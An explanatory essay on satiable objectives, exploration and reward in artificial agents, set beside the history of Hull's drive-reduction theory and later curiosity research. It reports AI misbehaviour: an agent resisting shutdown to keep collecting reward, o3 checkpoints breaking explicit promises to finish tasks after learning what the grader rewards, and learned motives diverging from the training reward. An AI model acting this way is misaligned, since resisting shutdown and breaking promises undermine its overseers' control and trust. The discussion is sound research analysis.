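# Satiable Drives and Exploration in Capable Agents

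## Satiable drives, exploration and the question between them

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that pushes an agent to act until something changes. Many drives are satiable. Hunger, for example, fades over a meal, and an animal that has eaten enough rests or turns to something else. Exploration means acting to learn about the world, which involves giving up some of what the agent could gain by using what it already knows. It is harder to explain this way, because animals investigate unfamiliar places even when they have no pressing bodily need. That observation was a major reason that psychologist Clark Hull's theory, which in the 1940s tried to explain all behaviour by the reduction of drives, lost support.

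Designers of artificial agents now face a version of the same problem. They can give an agent an objective that it can complete, after which more of the same adds nothing, but the agent may then learn too little about its surroundings to complete the objective well. Does a satiable agent explore enough by itself? If not, what must its designers add? And does that addition make the agent insatiable, so that more is always better for it?

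Researchers who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend like satiable objectives because an agent that has met its objective would gain little by seizing more resources or resisting the people who run it. Wants that are easy to satisfy also allow for cooperation. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which pushes most people to lie or steal only when they have no honest way to eat.

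### Hunger and the thermostat

A set point is the target value of an internal variable, and the drive grows with the distance from it. The usual example is a household thermostat, which Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, divides into four parts: the controlled variable (room temperature), a sensor that measures it, a comparator that checks the reading against the set point, and an effector (the heater or cooler) that acts on the difference. If the set point is 22 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the difference is 4 degrees and the heater runs. At 22 °C the difference is zero and the heater stops. A temperature above the set point is also an error, so at 30 °C the cooler runs.

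Hunger works roughly like a thermostat. Low blood glucose triggers it, eating restores the glucose, and the value of food changes along the way. Bhatia and Loewenstein report in *Drive States* that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, one of the brain areas that process reward, fire faster at the sight or taste of food when an animal is hungry than when it is full. Satiation, in which hunger declines and eating stops, requires a partly separate mechanism. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus, deep in the brain, can abolish the desire to eat, whereas damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus can make an animal overeat until it is obese. The thermostat comparison also leaves out a good deal, since the time of day or the smell of a kitchen can bring on hunger too.

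An unmet need can produce exploration without curiosity. Woodlice dry out easily, and *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion* describes how they run about erratically until the humidity around them is close to 100%, then come to rest. A woodlouse doesn't know where the damp places are, but it finds one because discomfort keeps it moving.

A control system can also act before the need appears. Billman's example is a furnace that starts when someone opens a window on a winter day, before the thermostat detects any cooling. Engineers call this feedforward, and it works only if the system has information about the coming disturbance, in this case from a sensor on the window.

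### Reward, policy and the cost of finding out

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, has its own vocabulary for behaviour. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action; the environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected return, where the return $G$ is the sum of rewards over time. If the task never ends, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight:

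$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines the reward of an outcome as the resulting fall in drive, $r = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$, where $D$ measures the distance from the set point. If a single variable has a set point of 10 and a current level of 6, and $D$ is the absolute difference between them, four units of food give a reward of 4. A fifth unit overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −1.

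An agent that starts out ignorant of its environment has to try actions to learn how much reward they bring. If it sees only a small part of the environment, it bases its policy on poor knowledge, but if it keeps exploring, it gives up reward it could have collected in the meantime. Amin and colleagues call this trade-off a crucial open problem in the field. Some methods explore at random, and others direct the agent towards what it has rarely seen. One common method is a curiosity bonus, which rewards novelty, surprise or learning on top of the task reward.

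Exploration normally fades as knowledge accumulates, because there is less left to learn that would change what the agent does. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) constructs an exception, an environment in which the agent can always increase its rate of reward by learning more, so the best possible agent never stops exploring. But rewards in that environment have no upper limit. An agent that can have enough food, in a world that doesn't change, should eventually reach a point where learning more about food would no longer benefit it.

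### Two rooms

Suppose an agent needs one meal a day. It knows that room A holds enough food for today. It has never looked into room B, and it thinks the chance of finding food there is one half. Searching room B takes effort, which the agent considers a tenth as bad as missing a meal. The search is also slow, so if the agent starts it only after finding room A empty, it goes without food that day. For simplicity, this example counts only tomorrow's meal.

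If room A is certain to have food tomorrow, the agent has no reason to open the second door. It will eat in room A whatever room B contains, so it would lose 0.1 by searching and gain nothing. Even a larger stock in room B would not make the search worthwhile, since a second meal is worth nothing to an agent that needs only one.

Now let $p$ be the chance that room A is empty tomorrow. Searching room B today saves a meal only if room A is empty and room B has food, which has probability $p \times \tfrac{1}{2}$ if the two are independent. The search is worthwhile when the expected saving, $p/2$ of a meal, exceeds the 0.1 of a meal that searching uses, so $p$ must be above 0.2. At $p = 0.4$ the expected saving is 0.2 of a meal and the agent should look. At $p = 0.1$ it is 0.05 and the agent should not. This agent, which has no taste for novelty, looks because of the value of information, meaning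 how much better it expects to do at its existing goals by having the information.

An agent with an insatiable objective, such as getting as much food as possible, behaves differently with the same rooms. If room B has an even chance of holding ten meals, searching it yields five meals on average and uses a tenth of a meal, so the agent opens the door while room A is still full.

The satiable agent's weakness is that it has to estimate $p$ itself. If room A has been full every day so far, the estimate may be close to zero, and the agent will have nowhere to eat the first time the room is empty. An agent that reacts only to present hunger does even worse, because it starts searching after it has already missed the meal. Real animals do better than this, and Keramati and Gutkin cite eating and drinking that begin before any detectable deficit. Whether an artificial agent explores enough therefore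 depends in large part on how well it foresees its needs.

A designer could also bypass the estimate with a curiosity bonus. If the agent gets a reward of 0.2 for seeing a new room, it opens the second door at once, even when its larder is full. With only two rooms, there is then nothing new left to see, but in an endless corridor of doors the agent has a reason to keep opening them no matter how many meals it has had.

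### Bounded reward, satiable objective, finite total

Whether the agent in the corridor is still "bounded" depends on the meaning of the word, which people use for three different properties.

A bounded reward limits how much an agent can get at each step, but not how much it can accumulate over time. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each day on which it eats, however much it eats. A second meal that day adds nothing, but a hundred days yield 100 and a thousand days yield 1,000. The agent therefore gains from whatever makes further days more likely, such as guarding its food or keeping its own power on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this argument about an agent that has taken control of its own reward signal. Such an agent could collect the maximum reward at every time step, forever, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

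Discounting easily puts a ceiling on an agent's total reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a day, rewards of 1 a day can never add up to more than 100. Yet the thousandth day still adds about 0.00004, so an agent that simply prefers larger totals will want that reward too, and will never have enough even though the total is finite.

A satiable objective is one the agent can complete, after which more of the same adds nothing or does harm. For example, "Put thirty meals in the store" is satiable if the agent gets a reward of 1 when the thirtieth meal goes in and nothing afterwards.

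Reward for the fall in drive has a finite total for a different reason from discounting. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in small grid worlds three needs, each starting at 0.5, and defined the drive as the sum of their squares, 0.75. Over an episode of $T$ steps the rewards telescope:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0$$

When hunger rises and the agent eats to bring it back down, it only regains the reward it lost as hunger rose. The total reward for an episode cannot exceed 0.75. For comparison, Metoyer also trained agents on a fixed bonus per event, such as picking up a key. Each bonus was just as limited in size, but an agent could keep earning it by dropping the key and picking it up again until the episode ended.

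| What the agent earns | Most in one day | Most in total | Does a further day add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each day with a meal | 1 | no limit | yes, 1 each time |
| The same, with $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1 | 100 | yes, less each time |
| 1 for filling the store, once | 1 | 1 | no, after the store is full |
| The fall in drive, from a starting drive of 4, without discounting | the drive at that moment | 4 | no, after the drive reaches zero |

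An objective with several parts is only as satiable as its least satiable part. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a diver who will fight to reach the surface when the oxygen tank fails but won't spend the rest of the week stockpiling canisters. If the diver also has an open-ended wish to improve the world, the combined objective is open-ended. Redwood Research raises a related worry about an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy part, the ambitious part directs nearly everything that remains.

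This applies directly to curiosity, since a bonus that never runs out is an open-ended part. Its practical effect depends on how much the agent loses by searching. A bonus of 0.05 per new room would not motivate the agent in the example, which loses 0.1 per search, but it would motivate a more capable agent that loses only 0.01.

Uncertainty can keep an agent working on even a single, simple objective. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that wants only to paint one car red, and that keeps spending effort to become more certain that the car is red and will stay red. The argument applies to an agent that values every increase in certainty, but not to one that would stop once it was 99% sure.

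### The reward in training and the motive it leaves behind

So far the objective has been whatever the designers wrote down. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that adjusts the policy during training, and what the trained agent pursues may differ from it. (Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for what its choices steer towards across many situations.) *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. During training, both behaviours had the same result.

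Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints of OpenAI's language model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of a training run, in this case one without safety training. They trained these copies further on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers. Some copies were trained on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and others on documents describing one that rewards honesty. The researchers then gave the copies a test in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% of the time after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On this test, at least, longer training made the model's choices depend more on what it believed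 the grader rewarded.

Training can also fail to find a policy that clearly earns more reward. In one version of the grid worlds, Metoyer added an action that reset all needs to zero. Metoyer calculated that solving the task still earned more reward than any way of abandoning it, and that the reset was worth using once or twice along the way. The cap on the total held throughout, but agents trained with a standard algorithm learned one of the tasks in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset.

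Capping the reward therefore doesn't guarantee a satiable agent. An agent trained on capped rewards could still develop an uncapped motive, such as wanting top marks on every task there will ever be. Ordinary training could also produce a satiable agent. Redwood Research imagines one that would not give up a guaranteed full score on the present task for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of scoring nothing.

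## Hull's drive-reduction theory and the experiments against it

Clark Hull of Yale published his theory in *Principles of Behavior* in 1943. Its central claim was that only the reduction of a drive reinforces a behaviour, making an animal more likely to repeat it. Hull hoped to derive the behaviour of all mammals from a short list of equations, and revised the list whenever an equation failed. *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949) gives a version with eighteen postulates and mentions twenty-six volumes of handwritten notebooks behind it. Few psychological theories have been exact enough to make so definite a prediction as Hull's did about an animal that has everything it needs.

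### From need to habit

A hungry rat in a cage with a bar that releases food has a need, because its body lacks food. Hull recognised four basic needs, which *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, by Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, lists as food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. A need produces a drive, which is uncomfortable and supplies energy but very little direction. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) compared drive to a car's engine, which is separate from the steering.

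Connections between stimuli and responses do the steering. Some are inborn, and they make a hungry animal more likely than chance to do something that ends the hunger. Sooner or later the rat presses the bar and eats, and its drive falls. The fall strengthens the connection between the sight of the bar and the act of pressing it. Hull's term for the strength of such a connection was habit strength, $H$, and in the 1949 version it grows with the number of reinforcements $N$:

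$$H = 1 - 10^{-aN}$$

The constant $a$ has to be estimated from experiments. If it is 0.03, ten reinforcements bring $H$ to about 0.5 and twenty bring it to about 0.75, because every ten reinforcements halve the remaining gap to 1.

Digestion is slow, so a rat that has just swallowed a pellet still lacks nutrients. Hull's 1949 wording allows for this, because it requires only that the sensory signal of the need, such as hunger pangs, falls. Some rewards still fit the theory poorly. Hebb pointed out that animals will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed them.

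### Habit multiplied by drive

The core formula of 1943 makes the tendency to act, $E$, the product of habit strength and drive:

$$E = H \times D$$

A rat with a habit strength of 0.75 and a drive of 0.8 has a tendency of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to press the bar. After a large meal its drive is zero, so the tendency is also zero. The habit remains, and the rat will press again when it gets hungry. Hull also assumed a threshold below which no response occurs. If the threshold is 0.1, this rat stops pressing once its drive falls below about 0.13.

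By 1949, while preparing the book that appeared in 1952, Hull had added more terms:

$$E = D \times V \times K \times J \times H$$

$V$ grows with the intensity of the signal that triggers the response, so it is larger for a loud buzzer than for a faint one. $K$, the incentive, grows with the weight of food the animal has been getting. $J$ shrinks as the delay between response and food gets longer. Hull also subtracted an inhibition that builds up each time the animal responds and fades with rest. Because the main terms are multiplied together, the product is zero if any of them is zero.

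Hull made $D$ depend on the number of hours since the animal last ate, which an experimenter could control. According to the 1949 postulates, drive rises roughly in a straight line for the first three hours and then levels off for a time. It rises again to a peak at about 59 hours, then falls to the threshold at around 100 hours as starvation weakens the animal.

Hull's theory predicts that an animal that is fed, watered, free from pain and sexually satisfied should rest, because its drive, $D$, is zero. It should also learn nothing new, since there is no drive to reduce. But Hull held that one need can partly energise habits learned under another, so thirst may be driving a fed rat that runs about. To refute the theory, an experimenter therefore has to rule out every need at once or find behaviour that none of them explains.

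### Money, approval and other learned reasons

People work hard for money and approval, neither of which meets a bodily need directly. Hull's theory explains this through two kinds of learning. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies both the rise and the sudden fall of a drive comes to arouse a secondary drive of its own, and one that repeatedly accompanies reinforcement becomes a reinforcer. People will work for money because it has bought food many times, and a child whose mother smiles while feeding it will later do things to get the smile. Ryan and colleagues add that a learned reinforcer loses its effect over time unless it is sometimes paired again with the reduction of a basic drive.

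Drive reduction explained behavior motivated by pain well. In 1948 Neal Miller, a colleague of Hull's at Yale, gave rats electric shocks in a white compartment. Later, with the shocks turned off, the rats learned to turn a wheel that opened a door out of the compartment. Their fear of the compartment was a learned drive, and escaping reduced it.

Learned reinforcement also made the theory hard to refute. Hebb reports telling more than 600 pupils at a city school, aged 6 to 15, that they did not have to work unless they wanted to. The punishment for disturbing others was to go out and play. Within a day or two, all of them found that they preferred some work to none. Hebb took this as a sign that people like work for its own sake, but a follower of Hull could answer that years of praise had made schoolwork a learned reinforcer. Hebb's better evidence comes from cases with no time to learn.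 Infant chimpanzees raised by keepers in a nursery from birth were terrified of strangers, although no stranger had ever hurt them.

### Learning a maze without food

The first experimental challenge came before the 1943 book. Hugh Blodgett (1929) ran hungry rats through a maze with six choice points, once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another found none for six days and was fed later in the home cage. During those six days, the second group kept making wrong turns at nearly the same rate and appeared to be learning little. On the seventh day, Blodgett put food at the end of the maze. On the next run, the group's errors dropped sharply, far faster than the first group's had over its early trials.

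Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) repeated the experiment with fourteen choice points and three groups. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day. On the twelfth day the third group made about as few errors as the group that was always fed, and afterwards it did slightly better. Tolman called this latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't yet show in behaviour. Ormrod (2008) reasons that the late-fed rats must have learned as much in the first ten days as the rats that had food throughout. On this view an animal can learn without reward, and reward affects whether it uses what it knows.

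The 1943 theory had trouble explaining such a sudden change because it counted the amount of reward as part of habit strength, which builds up gradually. Making incentive a separate term, $K$, helped a great deal. Suppose a rat has a habit strength of 0.75 and a drive of 0.8, and the other terms equal 1. If $K$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when food appears, the tendency to take the correct path jumps from 0.06 to 0.54 with no new learning. But the theory still had to explain how the rats formed the habit before they found any food. Defenders suggested that being lifted out of the maze at the end of each run was a small reward, and the rats that never found food did improve a little.

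That reply is hard to rule out, and the argument ran for decades. A 1951 review by Donald Thistlethwaite listed 76 references. In any case, latent learning was evidence against only half of the theory, the claim that learning needs reinforcement. It did not test the other half, that activity needs a drive, because Blodgett's and Tolman's rats were hungry. Their drive was well above zero, so the formula did not predict that they would rest. To test that claim, experimenters needed animals that were not hungry.

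### Animals with no obvious need

Rats in a maze don't reliably return to where they found food, which annoyed early experimenters. *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal* (Glickman, 1958), a doctoral thesis from McGill University, traces the observation to Karl Lashley. In 1918 Lashley ran 49 rats through a simple maze with one dead end. On the first run, 25 took the correct turn and got food. On the second run, only 8 of those 25 took it again, and the other 17 went to the side they had not yet seen.

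Hull's explanation was that every response leaves a brief reluctance to repeat it, so a rat that has just turned right is more likely to turn left next. In the early 1950s Kay Montgomery and Murray Glanzer separately tested this in a cross-shaped maze, starting the rat from opposite ends on alternate runs. A right turn takes a rat to the east arm if it starts from the south, and to the west arm if it starts from the north. The rats consistently entered the arm they had visited less recently, even though this meant making the same turn twice. They were avoiding a familiar place, which a reluctance to repeat a movement could not explain.

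Wayne Dennis had already found in 1935 that well-fed rats alternate in a maze without food. Glickman remarks that a follower of Hull must therefore first explain why such a rat runs at all.

Harry Harlow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin found something similar in monkeys. Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer (1950) gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of a pin, a hook and a hasp, which had to be undone in the right order. Four monkeys had the assembled puzzle for twelve days and got no reward for opening it, while four others had the same hardware already open. When both groups were tested on the assembled puzzle, the first did much better. These monkeys had learned to open it without food, water or escape from pain as reinforcement. Harlow attributed this to intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake.

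When the experimenters then hid food in the puzzle, the monkeys that had learned to solve it did worse. In Hull's formula, food raises the incentive, so performance should have improved. Glickman attributes the interference to hunger, which should also have helped, by raising $D$. The theory can explain the decline, because drive multiplies every habit the animal has, including the older habit of grabbing straight for food, and a monkey that pulls at the hasp before removing the pin can't open the puzzle. The original learning is harder to explain, because the monkeys received no reward for it.

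Robert Butler, also at Wisconsin, ran an experiment without even a puzzle, which Brown describes in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961). A monkey sat alone in a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. The blue door was always unlocked, and pushing it let the monkey look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to push the blue door and ignore the yellow one. Most continued for many hours, and they pushed more often the longer they had gone without a view. They would not learn to open a door to see a large dog or to hear a recording of other monkeys in distress.

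Miller's own laboratory produced perhaps the most awkward result for Hull's theory, because Arlo Myers and Miller (1954) were looking for evidence to support it. They wanted to know whether hunger could produce a learned drive, as pain had. They trained hungry rats to go from one compartment to another for food. Then they fed the rats fully and tested whether the rats would learn to touch a door to open it, just to reach the second compartment. If the first compartment had come to arouse a learned hunger, the rats should have learned this new response. They did, but so did control rats that had never found food in the apparatus. Food therefore could not explain the learning, and Myers and Miller attributed it to exploration.

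Other laboratories found that an even smaller reward was enough. Glickman lists experiments from 1955 and 1956 in which mice, rats and monkeys pressed a bar more often when each press made the cage brighter. A brief light is no use to a mouse, and it increases the stimulation that reaches the animal. If reward is always a reduction in something, it is odd that animals would work for this increase.

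The animals in these experiments learned specific responses that met no need on Hull's list. None of the experiments shows that an animal's drive was exactly zero, since Butler's monkeys may have been anxious and a fed rat may have had some other need. But as such cases accumulated, it became less plausible that a hidden need explained each one.

### The defence: one more drive

A defender of the theory could keep its structure and add to the list of drives. On this account, fed animals explore because they have a drive to explore. Exploring reduces the drive, and that reduction reinforces whatever the animal did to get the chance. Hebb thought that even the evidence from rats required this addition, if psychologists were going to think in terms of drives at all. Montgomery wrote of an exploratory drive, Harlow of a manipulatory drive and Butler of a drive for visual exploration. According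 to Zuckerman's *Theoretical Background*, theorists of the 1950s placed the source of such a drive in novel stimuli or tensions within the brain, whereas the older drives came from the viscera or hormones.

Myers and Miller suggested a different version, in which monotony and enforced inactivity build up a drive and variety lowers it. This boredom drive resembles hunger more closely, since it grows with deprivation. An encyclopedia article, *Stimulation Drives*, describes a similar but general drive for sensory stimulation, which gets stronger the longer the animal goes without any.

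An experiment with people gave the boredom drive striking support. Hebb recounts that William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott at McGill paid college students $20 a day, with food on request, to lie still and see, hear and touch as little as possible. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then grew steadily unhappier. Some could ask for a recorded talk on the dangers of alcohol, written for six-year-olds, and a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. One student who badly needed money left for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day. The theory treats money as a powerful learned reinforcer, yet this student gave up the higher pay to have something to do. Hebb acknowledged that a drive for varied stimulation easily accounts for that choice.

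Brown, the most careful of the defenders, preferred not to propose new drives where existing ones would do. Being shut in an opaque box may frighten a monkey a little, and seeing the familiar laboratory may calm it. In that case the reward for opening the door is a reduction in fear, which Hull's theory already covers. The monkeys' refusal to work for a view of a large dog fits this account well, but it would also fit if monkeys were curious about most things and afraid of dogs. Fear of confinement explains the puzzle experiment less well, because opening the hasp didn't release the monkey from anything or show it anyone familiar.

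Brown's more damaging objection to the rat experiments was that the new area used as a reward was usually larger than the one the rat left, and rats will work just for a chance to run. When later experimenters controlled for the extra space, novelty still worked as a reward, though not for hungry rats.

### Measuring the drive apart from the behaviour

Hunger is a useful explanation because an experimenter can set it in advance. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes the two operations that learning theorists had largely agreed on, which were depriving the animal of food or water for a stated number of hours and then measuring what it does. An experimenter can use the number of hours to predict the behaviour and then check whether the prediction was right.

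Exploratory drives often had no such first step. Brown complained that experimenters announced the drive only after they had seen the animal explore. If a rat approached a strange object, they said it had a curiosity drive, and if it avoided the same object, they said it had a fear drive, so either result confirmed the theory. Measuring novelty didn't solve the problem, because experimenters seldom rated an object's novelty except by how much the animal explored it. A laboratory rat that sniffs at a block of wood may be looking for food rather than exploring something new, since laboratory food often comes in rectangular pellets of about the same colour.

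The charge of circularity is fair to many of the experiments but not all. Butler varied how long monkeys went without a view and found that they pushed the door more often after longer waits. When Glanzer kept rats longer in the maze arm they had chosen, they were more likely to pick the other arm next. In both cases the experimenter set the deprivation first and the behaviour followed, as with food. The isolated students provide a different check, because they said they were unhappy as well as asking for the recordings. The case for a boredom drive is therefore considerably less circular than the case for a drive aroused by novel objects.

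It is less clear that there is only one such drive. Glickman observed that nobody had shown maze exploration, pressing a bar for light and seeking out problems to go together in the same animals. If they don't, each may need its own drive. Dalbir Bindra argued in 1958 that giving every reinforcer its own drive would produce a long list of names that explained very little, and Hebb also warned against multiplying drives.

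Hull's theory offers another way to test the proposal. If all drives feed into one general $D$, making an animal hungry should also make it explore more, at least where there is no competing habit of looking for food. The results Glickman surveyed do not consistently support this. John Dashiell found in 1925 that hungry rats explored a complex maze more than fed ones, but two later studies found little or no effect, and Montgomery found a substantial drop. In studies where animals pressed a bar to get light, hunger or thirst increased the rate of pressing in two, made no difference in one and decreased it in another. The experiments differed in their mazes, feeding schedules and the sex of the animals, so a factor such as the complexity of the maze may explain the conflict. But a theory with an exact formula should have predicted which result to expect.

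Researchers also measured a drive by what an animal would endure to satisfy it. In 1930 Henry Nissen reported that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a maze full of new objects. Ryan and colleagues say Hull's theory could not clearly explain this, since crossing the grid raises arousal. However, Glickman describes the data as highly suggestive but not statistically significant.

### Why more stimulation should be a reward

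Even if the new drive is measurable, the theory still requires that it be present before the response and fall afterward.

Harlow and Butler described visual exploration as a drive that external sights arouse. Brown objected that the monkey in the box can't see the laboratory until it has opened the door, so the sight of the laboratory can't have made it push. He suggested that the monkey might already have been motivated by the lack of anything to see, noises from outside, fear of confinement, or a learned expectation of seeing.

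The theory also has trouble explaining why animals approach strange objects they can see. If a strange object increases drive, an animal that seeks less tension should move away from it. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that a novel stimulus first arouses curiosity and then reduces it as the animal goes on looking. This provides the fall in drive that the theory requires, but it also implies that animals seek out an uncomfortable state so that they can relieve it. The boredom drive avoids this difficulty because the unpleasant state is present before the novel object appears.

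Neither version fits easily with what Hull wrote about reinforcement. In his 1949 postulates, the reinforcing event is a fall in the sensory signals that characterise a need. When a mouse presses a bar and the light comes on, the signals from its eyes increase. A defender who calls this a reduction has to suppose that monotony produces its own signal, which the light reduces. That is possible, but nobody had found such a signal, whereas researchers could at least look for hunger pangs. Brown recognised that if a confined monkey has a drive to see, then seeing must reduce it, and Harlow's own experiments support a drive-reduction theory. On that reading, though, they don't support a theory in which the drives come from bodily needs.

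This defence is weak because it can fit any behaviour an animal repeats. One can always name a drive to do it and say that doing it lowers the drive. Only the deprivation experiments give the claim some empirical content, and they cover a small part of the behaviour. Brown concluded that the need for a special exploratory drive was far from certain and that the motives of Butler's monkeys remained unclear. On Brown's reading, the animals in nearly all the studies could have been either tired of what they had been looking at or excited by something new. The argument continued after Hull died in 1952. In 1960, the *Journal of General Psychology* published a 25-page paper on it, *Manipulation-Exploration Drives and the Drive Reduction Hypothesis*.

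A boredom drive also changes what the formula predicts for a satisfied animal. Suppose a rat has eaten and drunk, is not in pain, and has no other bodily drives. In the 1943 theory, $D$ is then zero and the rat lies still. Now suppose each hour of lying still adds 0.05 to its boredom. With a habit strength for exploring of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.1, the rat is still at rest after two hours, when the product of drive and habit strength is 0.075. By the third hour the product is about 0.11, and the rat gets up and explores. Meeting all its other needs doesn't keep it at rest for good, because resting now raises its drive.

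## What replaced drive reduction, and whether curiosity satiates

Theories after Hull's no longer assumed that an animal with no unmet needs is inactive. They differed on what makes it active and whether anything it finds can make it stop. Curiosity might end when the animal finds an answer, as hunger ends with a meal. It might instead pause until something new appears, or continue no matter what the animal has learned.

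### Berlyne: conflict and a preferred level of stimulation

Daniel Berlyne, who began studying exploration in 1947, came to think that the term covers two different activities. In *Curiosidad y exploracion* (1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article, he calls one of them specific exploration, which starts when an animal lacks a particular piece of information. For example, a rustle in the grass may be a predator or the wind, so the animal has reason both to run and to keep feeding, and its brain can't favour either response without knowing more. Berlyne reserved the word "curiosity" for the discomfort of this state. Looking at the grass supplies the information, which settles the conflict and ends the discomfort.

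Berlyne's laboratory tested this idea by showing people blurred pictures and letting them press a key to see a second picture. In preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture, which showed people what they had been looking at, was a better reward than a sharp picture of something else. The reward also seemed greatest when the blur was moderate, so that people could see enough to make several guesses but not enough to recognise anything.

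In the other activity, diversive exploration, a bored animal looks for stimulation from any source that offers roughly the right amount of novelty, surprise, complexity or change, rather than for the answer to a particular question. Berlyne explained this by proposing that a nervous system works best with a certain amount of stimulation. Too much overwhelms it, and long monotony impairs it.

The preferred level works like a set point. Suppose an animal prefers a stimulation level of 5 and its bare cage provides 2. It searches until it finds a new object that raises the level to 5, then stops. As the object becomes familiar, the level sinks to 3 and the animal starts searching again. It can easily reach its preferred level, but it can't stay there without further exploration.

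There is decent evidence that people prefer a middle level of complexity. Adults in Berlyne's experiments generally looked longer at the more complex of two figures, but with extremely complex figures, looking time peaked and then fell. The peak varied widely from person to person.

The preferred level of complexity also changes with age. Maurice Hershenson found that newborns looked longer at a 2-by-2 chequerboard than at finer ones. Brennan, Ames and Moore found that 8-week-old babies preferred a board of intermediate complexity, while 20-week-olds preferred a 24-by-24 board. The younger babies could already tell the finest board from plain grey, so sharper eyesight can't be the whole explanation.

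*Competence Motivation*, a page from Psych Web's online textbook, summarises Edward Walker's theory of motivation. In this theory, each encounter with a piece of music or an academic subject makes it simpler for the person, so something too complex to enjoy becomes enjoyable and eventually boring. On this account, people can be satisfied with any given challenge, but they then move on to a harder one.

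### A less clean break than it looks

Berlyne's *Conflict, arousal, and curiosity* (1960) ends by sketching "a highly modified form of drive-reduction theory", although accounts of this period often present curiosity research as the end of drive reduction. Berlyne admitted that this ending would have surprised him when he was planning the book, since the original theory looked more and more inadequate even for hunger and thirst.

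If too much and too little stimulation are both uncomfortable, then whatever restores a middle level relieves discomfort, and that relief can reinforce behaviour, as Hull supposed. This account drops the requirement that the discomfort come from a bodily deficit.

Berlyne's curiosity also differed from Hull's general drive, $D$, in supplying direction as well as energy. It was a drive to explore the thing that had aroused it, whereas a rise in $D$, as Brown pointed out, can't by itself explain why an animal approaches a strange object instead of doing something else.

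Walker (1980), in *Berlyne's theoretical contributions to psychology*, compared Berlyne's work with seven characteristics of Hull's theory and concluded that Berlyne had dismantled and replaced all seven. Walker was judging Berlyne's whole career, including the work that came after his 1960 book. In 1960, Berlyne was still repairing Hull's theory rather than abandoning it.

### White: a motive with no finishing point

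In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) broke more sharply with drive reduction. He called the new motive effectance, the urge to have effects on one's surroundings. Its biological function was to build competence, the ability to deal with those surroundings well. A toddler who pulls out every drawer in the kitchen is finding out what pulling does, not making up for a lack of something.

The motive for this behaviour is always present and doesn't need a lack to trigger it. It shows when hunger, pain or fear isn't pressing, and an emergency interrupts it. Once the child has mastered a particular activity, it loses its appeal, and the child turns from the drawers to the cupboard doors. According to Psych Web, White held that such motives, unlike hunger and thirst, are never really satisfied. They improve the animal instead of returning it to a previous state.

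Effectance explains better than a need for stimulation why Harlow's monkeys learned to open a puzzle without reward. A hasp offers little to look at, but it moves when a monkey pulls it. But the theory is hard to test, because experimenters can vary hunger but not a motive that is always present. If a child stops playing, a follower of White can say that the activity no longer produces new effects, and if the child continues, that the motive is still at work. The claim that the motive is "never satisfied" is therefore closer to part of White's definition than to a measured result.

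### Deci and Ryan: needs that keep activity going

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan gave White's idea a structure that researchers could test. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* proposes three inborn psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (being close to other people). Deci and Ryan use "need" in the sense that a plant needs water to grow. A person whose three needs are met goes on doing interesting things.

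In Hull's theory the resting state is inactivity, but Deci and Ryan put the set point at "growth-oriented activity". Interest is enough to start a behaviour, and the behaviour continues as long as the person feels capable and free. Someone who plays the piano in the evening plays for the music, not to replenish a feeling of competence. But the pleasure would disappear if somebody forced the pianist to play or the piece were far too hard.

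This predicts that praise for solving a puzzle will increase a person's interest in puzzles, whereas eating reduces hunger. In experiments, people who heard that they had done well at an activity showed more interest in it afterwards than people who heard nothing, and people who heard that they had done badly showed less. The effect depended on whether they felt responsible for the result.

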